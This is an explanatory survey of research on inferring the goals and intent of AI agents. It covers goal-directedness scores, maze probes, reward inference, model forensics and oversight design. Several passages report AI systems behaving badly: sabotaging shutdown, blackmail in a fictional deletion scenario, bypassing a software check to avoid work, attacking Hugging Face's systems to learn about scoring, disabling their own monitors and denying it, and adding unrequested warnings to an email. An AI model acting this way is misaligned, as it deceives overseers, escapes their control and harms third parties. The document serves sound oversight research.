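Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with the problem of skill by measuring it first. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly. A score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

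In their simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about 10%. To find the model's full ability, the researchers ask it only to estimate the height of a block, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes the same errors and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

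Suppose two random blocks make a 15 cm tower and the two tallest make 17.5 cm. The simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model averages 16 cm. The model's score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. The half centimetre between 17 and 17.5 doesn't lower the score, because it comes from the model's limited skill at measuring.

The other three tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model only had to state the best division. In another, it also had to build the towers while some of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. The last task added the noisy measurements.

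Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The clearest sign was that every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more, though it evidently could have.

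The goal-directedness scores measured more than performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to order, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out which towers to build, so its score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests the score reflects a fairly general tendency. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results in the two-block task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouragement didn't close the gap.

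The method assumes that a model tries its hardest on the short tasks, which raises the same difficulty as the chess player who loses her queen. A model that did badly on those tasks on purpose would lower the estimate of its ability and so raise its score. The method also measures only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal that its training encouraged, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to how people and animals trade off an explicit goal against saving energy.

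The individual scores are a poor guide to current agents. All eight models are now old, and the researchers left out models that reason at length because those models often made up the environment's responses.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, the small model that did well at goal recognition, and examined its internal activity. The model saw a complete map of a grid, written as text, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side, with six densities of wall, from an open floor to a maze. The model had ten runs on each of ten grids for each combination of size and density, or 3,000 runs in total. A search algorithm worked out the best moves for comparison.

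The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. The researchers then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, such as by rotating or reflecting them, or swapping the start and goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. If the model had only learned to head for one side of the grid, as the CoinRun agent did, it should have done worse when the goal was somewhere else.

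The next tests added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The 75% is less striking given that only about 3% of moves were non-optimal and that, on an open grid, roughly half of all possible moves bring an agent closer to any given square.

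In a third test, the grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and 76% without it. With about 100 pairs of runs, this difference could be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because its training text described games in which keys matter. If so, both the goal in the prompt and a habit from training influence its behaviour. An observer who saw only the runs in which the model took the useless key might conclude that it wanted the key.

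### Looking for the map inside the model

An agent that takes a wrong turn may still be pursuing its goal but be mistaken about where the goal is. To find out how GPT-OSS represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The probes predicted whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

The best probes were right about 70% of the time. They located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but were worse at finding walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map the probe had recovered, and checked whether the model's wrong moves on the real grid would have been correct on that map.

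| Wall density | Moves that were optimal on the real grid | Mistakes that were optimal on the recovered map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (open floor) | 100% | – |
| 0.2 | 95% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 48% |
| 1 (maze) | 67% | 37% |

A faulty map could explain most of the mistakes on grids with few walls, but only about a third of those in mazes. However, the probe's poor performance on walls also matters most in mazes.

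The probes also recovered some information about the model's plans. A probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activity recorded just after the model finished reasoning, compared with 42% from activity recorded before it began. The earlier activity was slightly better for predicting longer sequences, but even then the probe got the first five moves right only 7% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. The map was also harder to recover from the later activity. Arghal and colleagues think the model moves from representing the whole grid to choosing its next step.

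There are two reasons to be careful about these findings. First, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the recovered map did, which is odd if the model was using the recovered map. The researchers attribute this to forcing the probe to pick a single square for the agent and another for the goal. Allowing several candidate squares improved the fit, but it also made more moves count as correct. Second, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity directly, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. Altering one layer at the positions where the probes had found the map didn't change the moves.

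Arghal and colleagues nevertheless argue that behaviour isn't enough to establish what an agent is pursuing. An agent that fails may be acting sensibly on false beliefs about the world. An agent with a harmful goal may behave well, or deliberately fail a test, because that serves its goal. The maze study suggests that probes could help with the first problem. It didn't test whether they help with the second, because the model had no reason to hide where it was going.

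### Does the goal depend on who is looking?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a particular formal model fits a system, and another observer could reasonably choose a different model.

One argument is that the same behaviour can fit many goals that differ only in fine detail. A mouse that runs across a grid to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. The run fits all of these goals, and there is no end to the distinctions one could draw.

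They also object that the formal models leave out other agents. If two mice are competing for the cheese and one walks away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The first mouse may be taking that reasoning into account. Methods for analysing such situations exist, but the amount of computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

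Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside an agent doesn't establish its goal either, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This result is weak evidence against probes like those in the maze study, which read one model's activity on a particular grid and don't compare the weights of separately trained networks. Raw weights are also especially hard to classify, because reordering the units in a network's hidden layers rearranges the weights without changing what the network computes.

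More troubling, part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse may have learned to look for something yellow, which in its environment is always cheese. The mouse then has no representation of cheese for a probe to find. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research in which mice learned to track their progress through a task, apparently without needing to represent its end point.

One reply is that goal-directedness may be useful to measure even if it is hard to define. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss this reply themselves and are sympathetic to it, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. MacDermott and colleagues partly do this by describing their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Two observers who agree on the variables will both get 0.19 for the mouse.

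Observers can also test competing descriptions of a goal. If they replace the cheese with a yellow block and the mouse runs to the block, "looking for something yellow" predicts its behaviour better than "looking for cheese". Some descriptions will still predict the behaviour equally well, but often the difference between them won't matter. For example, a shopkeeper who wants to keep mice out doesn't need to know which cheese they prefer.

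*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a proof that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. However, an observer can't infer both the agent's model and its goal from its behaviour without further assumptions.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose putting AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watching for features such as persistence, without first specifying a goal. They acknowledge that people will keep finding new uses for AI agents, so current simulations may not resemble future conditions.

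### Fitting reward functions to language models

Other researchers have fitted reward functions to language models. On Dennett's view, such a function is worth treating as a goal only if it predicts behaviour that the researchers didn't use to fit it.

The easiest models to check are those whose training reward is known. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models to avoid toxic text. They then looked for a reward function that scored the trained models' text above the text from before training. The recovered functions classified sentences as toxic or harmless with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. But for the smaller model, eight different functions performed about equally well, although some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones.

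In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) kept a probability distribution over reward functions and updated it in five rounds, each with new data. The distribution narrowed every time but, as in the example of the man giving up biscuits, growing confidence doesn't prove that the estimate is getting closer to the truth. As a better test, they trained the original model again using the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic or stopping abruptly. With rewards from later rounds, its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

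This is a good result, but the training had a single, simple aim. When Bou and colleagues repeated the exercise with helpfulness, the inferred reward picked the preferred text in only about 73% of pairs. A commercial assistant is trained with many aims at once, and there is no single true reward to compare the inferred reward with.

For models like these, researchers have mostly relied on stated choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing on a set of 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation:

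P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems as they get larger, including some that their developers wouldn't want, such as valuing AI systems above people.

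Consistent answers don't necessarily come from a stable goal, though. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that models' choices between risky options have become more stable, and suggests this may be because models increasingly calculate the expected value of each option. Models that do the same calculation correctly will get the same answer, whatever their goals.

The consistency also has limits. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models' estimates of what another person would pay for things. If the person would pay £30 for one lamp and £20 for another, they should pay £10 to swap the cheaper lamp for the more expensive one. The models' estimates broke rules like this, and no single utility function could reproduce them. The study tested models' judgements about people, not the models' own preferences, but the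 result matters for any assistant that uses such judgements to decide what its user wants.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' stated preferences affect how they work. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and the utilities predicted 94% of further choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as competitions, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other language models judged the entries without being told which outcome was at stake.

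| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51% |
| Urged to do well, against not urged | 77% |
| Told it is "world-class", against "skilled" | 61% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 41% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. The models may not have believed that anyone would fund the outcomes, but they weren't ignoring that part of the prompt, because the harmful outcomes made their work worse. For now, a utility function fitted to a model's stated choices is better evidence of how it will answer similar questions than of what it is working towards, for which it is poor evidence.

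A model's choices in one task seem to predict its choices in other tasks better than its questionnaire answers do. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had models play three games in which individual gain conflicts with the good of the group or the environment. They jointly inferred what each model valued and how it tended to go wrong, allowing for short-sighted planning, repeated moves and random lapses. A description fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others, whereas preferences from standard questionnaires did so only inconsistently.

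Abels and colleagues also gave the models personas with different priorities, such as concern for the environment, and the inferred preferences broadly matched those priorities. The preferences may therefore have carried over between games partly because the models were told to play a certain character.

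## Finding out why an AI agent did something harmful

Sometimes the observer already knows what an agent did and needs to know why. Suppose a company finds that one of its AI agents has deleted the code that monitors it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 essay on investigating such cases, points out that the right response depends on the reason. If the agent was confused and deleted the code to make a program run faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the agent was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way round the filter, so the company needs stronger and more expensive safeguards.

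The essay calls a harmful action misalignment if the AI system knowingly went against the user's intentions, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. The distinction depends on what the agent knew, so an agent with an innocent goal can still be misaligned. For example, an agent that knowingly breaks a rule to finish its user's task sooner is misaligned in this sense.

### Scope of agency and the intention quotient

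Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a way to measure how far an agent's behaviour looks like an attempt to bring about a particular outcome. Their main example is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. The method needs a model of the environment and the car's whole policy. For each state s along the way, a program calculates three probabilities of a collision: P(s) under the car's actual policy, Pmax(s) under the policy most likely to cause a collision, and Pmin(s) under the policy least likely to cause one. Two numbers follow from these:

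scope of agency = Pmax(s) − Pmin(s)

intention quotient = (P(s) − Pmin(s)) / (Pmax(s) − Pmin(s))

The scope of agency is how much the car could have affected the chance of a collision. The intention quotient is how close the car came to doing everything it could to cause the collision.

Suppose the probability of a collision is 0.7 under the car's policy, and other policies could have made it as high as 0.8 or as low as 0.1. The scope is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about 0.86. The car had a lot of control over the outcome and used it almost as a car trying to hit the pedestrian would. On sheet ice, the three probabilities might be 0.79, 0.80 and 0.73. The quotient is still about 0.86, but it means very little because the scope is only 0.07 and a collision was likely whatever the car did.

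The choice of alternative policies also matters. A car that stopped whenever the road was empty would hardly ever hit anyone, and comparing ordinary drivers with it would make them all look guilty. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore exclude from their traffic study policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

To judge a whole trace, the method averages the scope over all the states. It also averages the quotient, giving more weight to the moments when the car had more control. The investigator sets the thresholds. In the traffic study, the average scope had to be at least 0.5 for the method to give a result. A quotient of 0.75 or more then counted as evidence of intent, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

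The simulated accident happened at a pedestrian crossing on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the car's view. The quotient was 0.73 and the scope only 0.18, so the result was inconclusive. The program then generated similar, counterfactual accidents in which the car might have had more control. It varied how slippery the road was and where it was slippery, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. It added them five at a time until it had enough evidence or reached a limit of 100. The table shows the results for three cars with different policies, starting with the one above.

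| Car | Accidents analysed | Average scope | Average quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Evidence of intent |
| 2 | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Not enough evidence |
| 3 | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Evidence against intent |

The three cars were hard to tell apart with any confidence in the original accident, so the verdict on the first car rests mostly on 20 hypothetical accidents. Relying on these is reasonable when investigators have the car's whole policy and can calculate what it would do. But the verdict can't be more reliable than their model of the road, the car and the pedestrian.

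A quotient near 1 doesn't prove intent, because the method doesn't show what the car believed. If its camera had failed, the car might have driven straight over the crossing because it thought nobody was there. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say they can claim only "incomplete evidence" of intentional behaviour, partly for this reason.

A high quotient can also be a side effect of another goal. A car whose only goal is to arrive on time gives no weight to pedestrians, so it might drive much like one whose goal is to hit them. Schmidt's point about our jails applies here too, since the collision can be a consequence of what the car did without being the reason for it. An investigator could try to tell the two goals apart by simulating a pedestrian standing well off the car's route. A car trying to hit people would turn towards the pedestrian, while one trying only to arrive on time would drive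 past.

### Model forensics

Nobody can list every state a language-model agent might reach while editing code, or work out its best and worst policies. But investigators can often run the agent again in the same situation with one thing changed, and they can read what it wrote before it acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of investigation model forensics.

*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the essay, describes a two-step procedure. Investigators first read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting, to form hypotheses about why it acted as it did. This text doesn't always describe the reasons accurately, so they then test each hypothesis by changing the instructions or the environment and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. They usually can't look up the true reason, so they rely on several independent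 tests giving the same answer.

All this requires recreating the incident, so the company must at least have saved the messages and the files as they were at the time. If the agent used live websites, the investigators may also need to simulate the sites' responses.

The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, researchers planted false and damaging claims about Anthropic in the search results given to its model Claude Opus 4.5, and the model made up different results. This looked like deception, but closer inspection showed that the model had taken the planted text for an attempt to hijack it with hidden instructions, which it had been trained to ignore.

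In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in a fictional scenario where it faced deletion. The prompt included an instruction to think about what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When researchers removed that instruction, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

These ten cases are a good reason not to assume the worst, but they can't show how often alarming behaviour is harmless, because they were chosen to make that point. Some of the explanations are also partial. Removing one instruction shows that it caused much of the blackmail, but doesn't explain the remaining 18%. In another case, a model took overly aggressive actions because it was too eager to complete the user's goals. By the essay's definition, that would still be misalignment if the model knew the user would object.

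### What a changed prompt can reveal

Aditya and Gerson carried out several investigations of this kind and found that changing the situation was the most effective way to test a hypothesis. One of their examples shows that the results can also be hard to interpret. They asked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese language model, to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When they replaced the surveillance details with routine content, it never added one.

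The model gave many reasons for its warnings, such as ethics, the law and protecting investors. Aditya and Gerson removed the basis for each reason in turn. Removing the ethical content lowered the warning rate the most, from 65% to 35%. Ethics wasn't the reason the model gave most often, so an investigator who ranked the reasons by counting them would have got the order wrong.

But concern about ethics wasn't the whole explanation either. The rate fell to about 3% only when several reasons were removed together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden seemed to make no difference on its own, but had an effect once other reasons were gone. This can happen if any one of several reasons is enough to prompt a warning. Removing one then changes nothing because those that remain are still enough, so an investigator who tests each reason separately may wrongly conclude that none matters.

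They also kept the content the same and changed who would receive the email:

| Recipient | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| The company's board | 88% |
| A reporter | 29% |
| A regulator | 23% |
| Landlords | 11% |

If the model's main goal had been to stop the surveillance, it should have readily warned the regulator or the reporter. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake in the company matters. That fits the board's high rate, but changing the recipient also changes other things. For example, the model may have treated a board, but not a reporter, as entitled to see an internal legal review. Aditya and Gerson themselves warn that it can be difficult to know what a change to a prompt has altered.

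### The agent that avoided the work

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model in the same family. The researchers asked it to add an automatic check to a software project. The check stops anyone from saving changes while the project contains a common type of programming error. The project already contained many of these errors, so the check blocked the model's own changes. The model could either fix all the errors or bypass the check, which would violate its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

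Its chain of thought suggested a motive. The model often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes argued that its own approach was "more proper than the user's". The researchers first asked whether it was really avoiding work, and tested two predictions:

- If the model was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors.
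- If the model had misunderstood the task and thought it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes give that answer when asked what someone else should do in the same situation. It never did.

Together, these results are strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding. The model could identify the right course of action, and was more likely to avoid it when it involved more work.

The researchers then tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove of the shortcut. They reasoned that if it knew, it would try to cover up what it had done. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the shortcut, and a broad one, which would catch it. The model was no more likely to choose the narrow review after taking the shortcut than after doing the work properly.

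They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that they could easily be wrong. The model might have suspected a test, found the choice of reviews confusing, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

Because of the last possibility, the missing cover-up is only weak evidence that the model didn't know the user would disapprove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator starts out 50% sure that the model knew. If only half of all models that knew would ever hide a shortcut, seeing no cover-up lowers the probability to 33%. Repeating the test a thousand times wouldn't help much if the willingness to hide things is a fixed trait of the model. The remark about a "more proper" approach suggests that the model knew it wasn't doing what the user had asked, though it may have believed the user would accept the change.

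### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The same evidence can also lead careful people to different conclusions about motive. In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could continue, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did this less often. One obvious interpretation was that the models wanted to survive.

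Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues for a simpler explanation. The researchers recreated the situation with Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its reasoning. When it failed to comply despite a warning that it must allow the shutdown, it always wrote that it needed to finish the maths task or at least save its progress. The user had asked for both the answers and the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. The researchers then varied the instructions, with 1,000 runs of each version:

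| Situation | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instructions about shutdown | 7% |
| The model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown matters more than anything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No instructions about shutdown, which comes only after the task | 100% |

The researchers counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including an attempt by the model to submit its answers early. The first row therefore doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in 93% of runs.

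The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and on o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in tests of 500 runs each. Google DeepMind concluded that the resistance came from unclear instructions and that this test is poor evidence of a drive to survive. The wipe-and-replace version is especially informative because a model that valued its own survival should have resisted more when the threat was greater.

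The clearer instructions said that shutdown came first, but they also told the model to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes stopped responding in the belief that this was how to comply. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much each change contributed. Finding no resistance in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The researchers acknowledge that resistance might reappear with more runs or in a modified test.

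Clearer instructions didn't work so well in every study. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a later study of thirteen models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. It counted a model as resisting only if it managed to answer more questions after the point when it should have shut down. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instructions about shutdown. An instruction to allow it nearly eliminated resistance in two of them, but not in xAI's Grok 4:

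| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Thorstad gives four reasons not to treat this study as evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The task involved no serious harm, it was one task in one study, the persistent resistance came mostly from one model, and Google DeepMind's clearer instructions had removed resistance elsewhere. The last reason doesn't apply directly to Grok 4, because Google DeepMind didn't test it. Unclear instructions are also a less convincing explanation for Grok 4's 67%, since it had been told what to do if the two instructions conflicted. It might still have treated getting round the shutdown as part of the puzzle, as Gemini sometimes did.

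Critics of Google DeepMind's analysis accepted its results but disputed its interpretation. One argued that protecting a task is itself a motive for resisting shutdown. An agent doesn't have to value its own survival to resist, because it can't finish the maths if someone turns it off. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, which is why many researchers expect capable AI systems to resist shutdown. On this view, the clear instructions worked because the model prioritised following them over finishing the task. Developers would need a different instruction for every other harmful shortcut the model might find.

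One of the researchers replied that protecting a task the user has just set is importantly different from wanting to survive whatever the task. If models mostly get their goals from instructions, people can add a rule that allowing shutdown always takes priority over the task. The critic answered that a model could resist shutdown without a lasting wish to survive, because it could work out in each conversation that being shut down would prevent it from achieving its current goal.

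Another commenter compared the test to a maths quiz in which the teacher says, "If someone comes to take your pen, let them." Hardly anyone would hide the pen. Google DeepMind's researchers thought an escape room was a better comparison, because players expect surprises and treat a warning as part of the game. Gemini's reasoning partly supports this. In 89% of the runs where it did not comply with the instruction to allow a shutdown, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

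The experiments are good evidence against a strong drive to survive in the models that Google DeepMind tested. They can't settle the rest of the dispute, because both sides predict that resistance will disappear when the instructions are clear enough. One side says clear instructions help the model understand what the user wants, and the other says it already understood but now has a stronger reason to comply. The question that the researchers put to Kimi K2 Thinking could help distinguish these explanations. If a model answers that another model in the same position should allow the shutdown, but resists its own shutdown, unclear instructions are probably not the reason it resists.

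### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve exploiting software flaws, and had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

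OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings, which draw on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents shared and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' chains of thought.

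To find out why the agents attacked, the investigators looked at 100 that joined during the busiest hour. They had AI agents label the reasons in each transcript, allowing several per attacker.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the program that scored their work, or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Get passwords or equipment that the group could use | 66 |
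| Look around for anything useful | 44 |
| Another agent assigned the work, or they were dividing it up | 25 |
| Reset the software they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scoring program was the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive for about 30. METR notes that these two motives were often hard to separate.

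The attack makes sense only if you know what the agents wrongly believed. Many had tasks they couldn't possibly complete in the intended way, but they had found another way to produce the right answers. They thought the scoring program would check how they had got those answers and reject them, so they went looking for information about how it worked. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers. An observer who assumed the agents knew this would have no idea why they were attacking another company.

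The agents were mistaken about the scoring, but the attack was knowing misconduct in pursuit of a fairly mundane goal, passing a test, rather than a mistake in the essay's sense. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and the investigators found none that thought it was allowed. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did.

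The finding that agents knew they were breaking the rules is more reliable than the count of their motives. METR's team didn't have time to check the labels in detail. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice. About 5% of the attackers ran on the same model.

The reviewing agents also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. One attacker had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, but the reviewing agent's report didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. A second reviewing agent then suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem. METR couldn't rule out that the reviewing agents had deliberately misled the investigators. The attackers had also altered small parts of some records, and may have made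 other changes that nobody noticed.

Even with perfect labels, the investigators could carry out only the first step of model forensics. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so the investigators couldn't rerun it under different conditions. The table therefore counts the reasons that agents wrote down, but Kimi K2.5's most common stated reason wasn't the one that influenced it most. METR thinks that the impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. One way to test this would be to give the same model only tasks it could solve and see whether it still joined an attack.

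The agreed scope also left out some of the questions that matter most for deciding what to do next. The investigators didn't examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had led to this behaviour.

### Two cases without a satisfying explanation

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two more cases in which agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra was reusing code from a different project when it took out its own monitor, and it afterwards denied this to the programmer.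 OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

OpenAI said it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation. It hadn't determined whether the agents were following their instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

In the first case, the agent may have switched off the alerts because it thought they counted as messages. Investigators could test this by running the agent again without the instruction about the chat app. If it still switched off the alerts, that explanation would be much weaker. They could also keep the instruction but replace the security alerts with harmless ones, such as meeting reminders. An agent that was only trying to avoid sending messages should switch those off too.

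The false denial in the second case, also reported in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), looks more like intent. But it would be a lie only if the agent knew that it had removed the monitor. It might have left the monitor out without noticing, or lost track of what it had changed. Investigators could check whether its reasoning mentioned the monitor before it answered the programmer. They could then repeat the copying task with an unrelated part of the program in the monitor's place. Carelessness would be the better explanation if the agent left that part out just as often and also denied it, but OpenAI would have much more reason to worry if the agent left out only the monitor.

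## Using inferred intent in oversight

People who oversee an AI agent may need to know whether it did something forbidden, whether a series of its actions serves a goal that nobody approved, or whether it meant to do what it did. They can often answer the first question without inferring a goal, but not the other two.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers, but a manager has to approve any payment above £1,000. If the agent pays £5,400 without approval, a simple program can catch it by comparing the amount with the limit. Now suppose the agent makes six payments of £900 to the same caterer, each of which is allowed. They might be for six lunches, or the agent might have split a single bill of £5,400 so that no manager would see it. To tell which, the overseer has to ask what an agent with each goal would have done. If the caterer sent six invoices over six weeks, the lunches explain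 the payments well. If it sent one invoice and the agent made all six payments that afternoon, splitting the bill is a much better explanation.

The company could add a rule about the total paid to one supplier in a week, which would catch this trick but not a different one. Like a plan library, a list of forbidden sequences covers only what someone thought of beforehand.

Even if the agent did split the bill, it may have done so because it thought £1,000 was the most the bank's software could send at once, rather than to avoid the manager. The payments would look the same either way, but the company should rewrite the instructions if the agent misunderstood and restrict what it can do if it avoided the manager deliberately. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as separate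 things for monitoring to detect.

What an agent intended can depend on what it believed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The access was unauthorised whatever the models believed, but whether they meant to break into a real organisation's systems depends on whether they still thought they were in a simulation.

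### Actions, reasoning and internal activity

A monitor is now often another language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) explains that the monitor reviews the agent's actions, chain of thought, or both. Some developers also examine the agent's internal activity.

An agent has to act to do any damage, so a record of its actions is the most direct evidence of what happened. The record is usually enough to show that the agent broke a rule, but it is weaker evidence of why, since the same six payments fit two goals. It is no use if the agent can alter it. In AISI's simulated tests, a monitor that saw only the models' actions failed to catch recent models more often than earlier ones. It still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated steps, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the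 tests.

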